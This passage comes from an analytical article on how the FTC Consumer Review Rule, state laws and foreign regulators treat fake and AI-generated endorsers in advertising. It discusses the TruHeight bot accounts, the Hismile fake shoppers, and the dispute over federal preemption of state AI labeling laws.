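A consumer review is an evaluation on a site that collects evaluations. A consumer testimonial is an advertising message that people are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone who has used the product, so the Rule can cover videos as well as written reviews. The Rule also covers celebrity testimonials, and National Law Review explains that a hired influencer's post about a product counts as a testimonial.

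The Rule has separate knowledge requirements for violations and for penalties. A business that creates a fake testimonial can break the Rule without any proof of what it knew. A business that only spreads a testimonial about its own product breaks the Rule if it "knew or should have known" that the testimonial was false. NADA, the American car dealers' association, advises its members that whether a business should have known depends on the facts of each case. As is usual under FTC rules, penalties also require actual or implied knowledge that the conduct was deceptive and prohibited.

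Neither requirement would help the agency that invented Dr. Nora, the fictional physician who sells joint capsules, because it created her testimonial and knew she wasn't real. The supplement brand would have to explain how it approved the video without wondering who she was. It would be in a stronger position under New York's labeling law, which applies only to advertisers with actual knowledge. An affiliate who generates a new doctor with her own story has also created a testimonial. If an affiliate only reposts the clip, a court would have to decide whether earning commission on the capsules counts as selling them.

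The Rule doesn't cover everything in Dr. Nora's video, however.

| What the video conveys | Does the Consumer Review Rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| The capsules cured her knees | Yes, because she doesn't exist and never took them |
| She is a real woman | Yes, if this is part of a testimonial and matters to buyers |
| She is a doctor | Not on its own |
| The capsules relieve joint pain | Not on its own |
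| She is independent of the seller | Mostly no, because the Rule's disclosure duties concern company insiders |

All five can be deceptive under Section 5, and the Endorsement Guides explain why, but a first offense under Section 5 normally leads to an order and no penalty. The Rule allows the brand to be fined for the story about her knees even on a first offense.

The Rule's omission of false credentials is a serious weakness. A fake doctor who says "I recommend these capsules to my patients" claims expertise, not that she has bought or taken them. The FTC could plausibly argue that a doctor who has tested or recommended a product has "experience" with it, or that one with a large following is a celebrity. But a careful seller could avoid the FTC's easiest case by having its invented doctor talk only about patients. An invented institute may also fall outside the Rule's testimonial provisions,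 which FTC staff say don't include endorsements by organizations, though another section prohibits a business from passing off a review site or organization it controls as independent.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, a figure that dates from January 2025 and that Everything-PR still gave as current in October 2026. The Rule doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court treated each of forty invented customers as one violation, the maximum would be about $2.1 million, and counting every showing of every advertisement would make it implausibly large. Judges must consider the company's culpability, its history and its ability to pay, so a small seller would probably pay far less than the maximum.

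### Warning letters and lawsuits

The FTC announced no action under the Rule for fourteen months. On December 22, 2025, the same day it set aside its order against the AI writing company Rytr, it announced that it had sent warning letters to ten companies. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls them the agency's first public enforcement action under the Rule.

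The FTC didn't name the companies. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies* describes the published letter, in which the FTC redacted the conduct but gave examples. These included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtaining reviews from people who had no experience with the product. The FTC told each company that it had "reason to believe" there had been a violation, but that this was not a formal determination. The letters still put ten companies on notice, which would make it much harder for them to deny knowledge if the FTC later sought penalties.

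The first known case under the Rule was brought in April 2026 against the supplement company TruHeight. On May 11, the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general filed the second, against Premium Home Service. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, they allege that the company advertised as a local repair business near each customer but employed no technicians. It allegedly bought fake reviews, had employees and relatives write others, and attached pictures of real people to make the reviews look legitimate. The plaintiffs are seeking civil penalties under the Rule. If a company used AI-generated faces instead, there would be no real person who could recognize their own photograph.

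The FTC has brought at least two more cases involving reviews, though neither has a known connection to synthetic people. In October it sued Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images). FTC (2026) announced that a court had temporarily halted the firm's activities. Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) lists deceptive review practices among the allegations but does not mention the Rule.

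The largest sum came from Shein, the fast-fashion retailer, which agreed in November to pay $100 million. *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the money will compensate customers and that the FTC accused the company of misleading them about shipping times, cotton and the authenticity of its reviews. The settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews, and Shein said it wasn't admitting liability. Because the case covered so much else, the $100 million is a poor guide to what a fake endorser would cost.

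### TruHeight's invented customers

The FTC's case against TruHeight is the closest the agency is known to have come to penalizing a company over a synthetic endorser. TruHeight sold gummies, capsules and shakes that supposedly made children and teenagers taller.

The FTC's *TruHeight Complaint* alleges that employees who hadn't used the company's products wrote many of the several thousand five-star reviews on its website. In one review, a parent described measuring a 13-year-old daughter and finding her an inch taller. The complaint also alleges that the company offered customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews.

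The AI-generated customers appeared on Facebook and Instagram. In May 2023 TruHeight hired a contractor to run automated profiles that would comment on its posts and respond to people who had engaged with them. Eden Stelmach, one of its two chief executives, told the contractor to disguise the accounts' internet addresses so that Facebook wouldn't detect them. By October Stelmach had complained that almost 50 accounts had been suspended in a week and that the bots were "not sounding or looking like real people".

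The contractor replied that it had bought 156 accounts and made around 20 itself, and that 97 still worked. It was using ChatGPT to write the comments and considered the results quite good, since people flagged only 15 of every 100. Some of the sample comments it sent TruHeight described customers' supposed experience with the products.

The bots were very basic AI brand personas, each with a profile and a few sentences. The FTC included them in a count under Section 5, alongside the other fake and incentivized reviews, and used the Consumer Review Rule only for reviews by employees and offers of discounts after October 21, 2024. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* and National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) both describe the bots as part of the alleged Rule violations, but the wording of the counts doesn't support this. The FTC most likely left the bots out of its charges under the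 Rule because their documented activity took place in 2023, before the Rule existed.

TruHeight also didn't pay a civil penalty. The FTC order enters a $4 million judgment as monetary relief and suspends the rest once the company and its two owners pay $750,000, because they couldn't afford the full amount. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Stelmach told NutraIngredients that the company had cooperated fully and wouldn't appeal (*FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims*, 2026). In December 2024, after the FTC demanded information from it, TruHeight said it had removed all customer reviews from its website.

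The FTC has obtained money from a company partly over AI-written customers, but no American regulator is known to have won a civil penalty over such customers, or to have brought a case over an AI-generated face or voice that endorsed a product. The record in other countries is less certain, because a small national authority's decision can get little attention abroad.

The order does expose TruHeight itself to penalties. It prohibits the company and its owners from misrepresenting that a reviewer or testimonialist exists, and its definition of a testimonial includes depictions of a person's likeness. If they now advertised height gummies with an invented teenager, each violation could cost them up to $53,088. The FTC's two sitting commissioners supported the case, and *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026) stresses the importance of enforcing the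 law here. Their support is consistent with their decision to drop the Rytr order, since they were reluctant to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its users might do, whereas TruHeight was a seller that invented customers itself.

The case also suggests why there are so few others. The law was easy to apply once the FTC had the emails between TruHeight and its contractor, but the FTC needed an investigation to get them, and the settlement came almost three years after the bots started. Most of the accounts in the network of fake doctors that Maldita.es documented were less than a year old. A seller that changes its name and avatars every few months could be gone before a similar case was settled.

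Opponents of new laws can reasonably point out that a shortage of investigators would also limit enforcement of a labeling law, since an official would still need to find the seller. The record so far is therefore stronger evidence that regulators need more staff and better access to advertisers' identities than it is of a gap in Section 5.

### Employees who posed as shoppers

The closest parallel involving human endorsers is from Australia. Hismile, which sells teeth-whitening and other personal care products, posted videos in which its own employees, presented as random shoppers, tried its products in public and appeared pleased with the results.

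On June 12, 2026, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) announced that it had issued Hismile seven infringement notices. AdNews' *ACCC fines Hismile $138,600 for misleading advertising* (2026) reports that Hismile paid 138,600 Australian dollars, or 19,800 per notice. Some of the notices were for claiming that a tooth gloss removed stains when it only hid them temporarily, so only part of the total was for the fake shoppers.

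According to Information Age's *Hismile fined for fake social media reviews*, the company also promised to set up a compliance program, publish a notice about the case on its website and social media, and never again present staff as members of the public in reviews. The law firm Mallesons describes the misleading content as "admitted", though paying an Australian infringement notice isn't in itself an admission.

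Hismile's videos were misleading because they suggested that the company had found independent customers by chance, when the people shown were its employees. Those employees did have teeth, and they may have liked the products. An AI-generated shopper would give the same false impression of independence, and would also falsely imply that the shopper had teeth and an opinion of the products. If Hismile's videos broke Australian law, it is difficult to see how synthetic versions could have complied with it.

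Shortly before, the ACCC had penalised PhotobookShop, which makes printed photo albums. Mallesons says this was the regulator's first financial penalty for undisclosed paid influencer reviews and for manipulating influencers' content. In its statement *PhotobookShop pays penalties for influencer reviews*, the ACCC reminded influencers, the businesses that hire them and "any third party facilitators" of their obligations. That warning would also cover an agency that supplies avatars instead of influencers.

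Infringement notices are quick because the regulator doesn't have to go to court, but the penalties are small. PPC Land's *Hismile fined $138,600 by ACCC for fake shoppers and misleading stain claims* (2026) notes that court penalties can be substantially larger. The maximum for a company is at least 50 million Australian dollars per breach. A large brand could treat a 19,800-dollar penalty as a minor advertising cost, and the public notice might hurt it more.

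The EU's blacklist and its British equivalent both ban posing as a consumer and commissioning fake endorsements, so European regulators have laws that fit these cases well. Their best-known recent results concern platforms. After an investigation that began in 2021, Google and Amazon each promised Britain's Competition and Markets Authority in 2025 that they would do more to detect fake reviews and punish the businesses that benefit from them. Neither company paid a fine. A consumer organization, not a regulator, criticized the Danish companies with AI-generated customers.

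### States, customers and competitors

State attorneys general may be more important than the FTC for this kind of advertising. Nearly all can sue under state laws much like Section 5, and many of those laws allow civil penalties for a first offense. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. States can also divide the work or support one another's cases. Maine joined the FTC against the advertising agency that made up diet pill customers for radio ads, and Minnesota sued Premium Home Service separately on the same day as Illinois and the Justice Department. Pennsylvania used a medical licensing law against Character.AI without waiting for the FTC.

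A state's interest in a case can still depend on who its attorney general is and how many residents complain. States have as much trouble as the FTC finding companies that sell mostly through short-lived accounts, and they are less able than the FTC to pursue companies abroad.

Customers can't sue under the FTC Act or the Consumer Review Rule, so they rely on state consumer law. Customers sued TruHeight in New York over its growth claims in March 2026, a month before the FTC announced its settlement. Truth in Advertising's page on *TruHeight supplements* lists the suit as pending. *Seeing Stars* mentions class actions in Florida, California and Illinois over some of the practices the Rule prohibits.

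Few people would hire a lawyer over a $50 jar of capsules, so most cases need a group of customers and a defendant able to pay them. Many online sellers require customers to accept private arbitration and give up group claims. Customers also have to discover that the endorser was invented, which is hard when the fake is convincing. A buyer who got no relief may conclude only that the capsules didn't work for her.

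Competitors are better placed to spot deception because they know the product and watch each other's advertising. Humann's suit over Rosabella's "doctors" shows what a rival can uncover and will pay to challenge in court. But competitors sue to protect their sales, so a small company that invents customers for a product without close rivals may never face such a suit.

A competitor can complain more cheaply to NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, which is part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. Most NAD cases begin with a competitor's complaint, though NAD also monitors advertising and opens some cases itself. Its lawyers ask the advertiser for evidence, consider both sides' arguments and publish a decision, usually within months. An advertiser that disagrees can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board.

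NAD can't fine anyone, compensate customers or compel an advertiser to take part. It can recommend changes, and if a company refuses to participate or comply, NAD can refer it to the FTC. Established brands usually follow its decisions because they don't want the publicity or a federal investigation. NAD would be a good place to settle whether an AI label keeps a persona's claim that "it cured my pain" from being misleading, since a published decision would guide other advertisers. The decision would have no effect on an anonymous company selling a liver cleanse through fake monks, because that company has no reputation to protect.

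### The federal challenge to state AI laws

States that want to go beyond general deception law face opposition from the White House. On December 11, 2025, the day New York's governor signed the synthetic performer law, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation described in the order as onerous.

The order instructed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most objectionable. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The order criticized a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in particular, on the grounds that it might force AI systems to give false results.

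An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override, or "preempt", state law by statute, and a court can find that a state law conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. Trump therefore told the FTC to explain when the ban on deception in Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state laws that require AI systems to alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a company forced to make its model less truthful would be deceiving its users, so it couldn't obey both the state law and Section 5.

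The draft policy statement that the FTC published for comment in July 2026 deals with both AI accuracy and preemption. As a draft it has no legal force, and a final version would only announce the agency's interpretation. Three objections make the preemption theory doubtful:

- Congress didn't write a general preemption clause into the FTC Act, and states have enforced their own deception laws alongside it for decades.
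- Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, following the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*.
- A company can usually obey both laws, because a state rule that requires a disclosure doesn't require a lie.

The last objection is especially strong for labels. New York requires the seller to add a true fact to the advertisement, which makes deception less likely, without requiring anyone to change what an AI model generates. The same goes for Maine's requirement that a sales bot identify itself. It would be strange for the FTC to argue that Section 5 prevents a state from making Dr. Nora's brand disclose that she is artificial.

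Free speech is a more promising argument against the labeling laws, and the executive order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state disclosure requirements that might violate the First Amendment. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. "This person is AI-generated" is factual, short and easy to add. The requirement is easiest to defend for an invented customer, because leaving out the label would mislead people about whether anyone had used the product. It is harder to defend for a synthetic person who appears in a crowd and endorses nothing, because the state would have to explain what deception the label prevents. A legislature worried about a challenge could limit its law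 to synthetic people who endorse a product, much as South Korea did.

The dispute could weaken labeling laws even if no court strikes one down. An attorney general may not want to spend money defending a $1,000 fine against the Justice Department, and legislators elsewhere may wait to see what happens to New York. States can still use their older laws on deception, fraud and professional licensing, which apply to both human and synthetic endorsers and are much harder to attack as regulation of AI. Those laws already cover Dr. Nora's invented recovery and medical degree. If the labeling laws fell, advertisers whose synthetic presenters say nothing false would gain the most.
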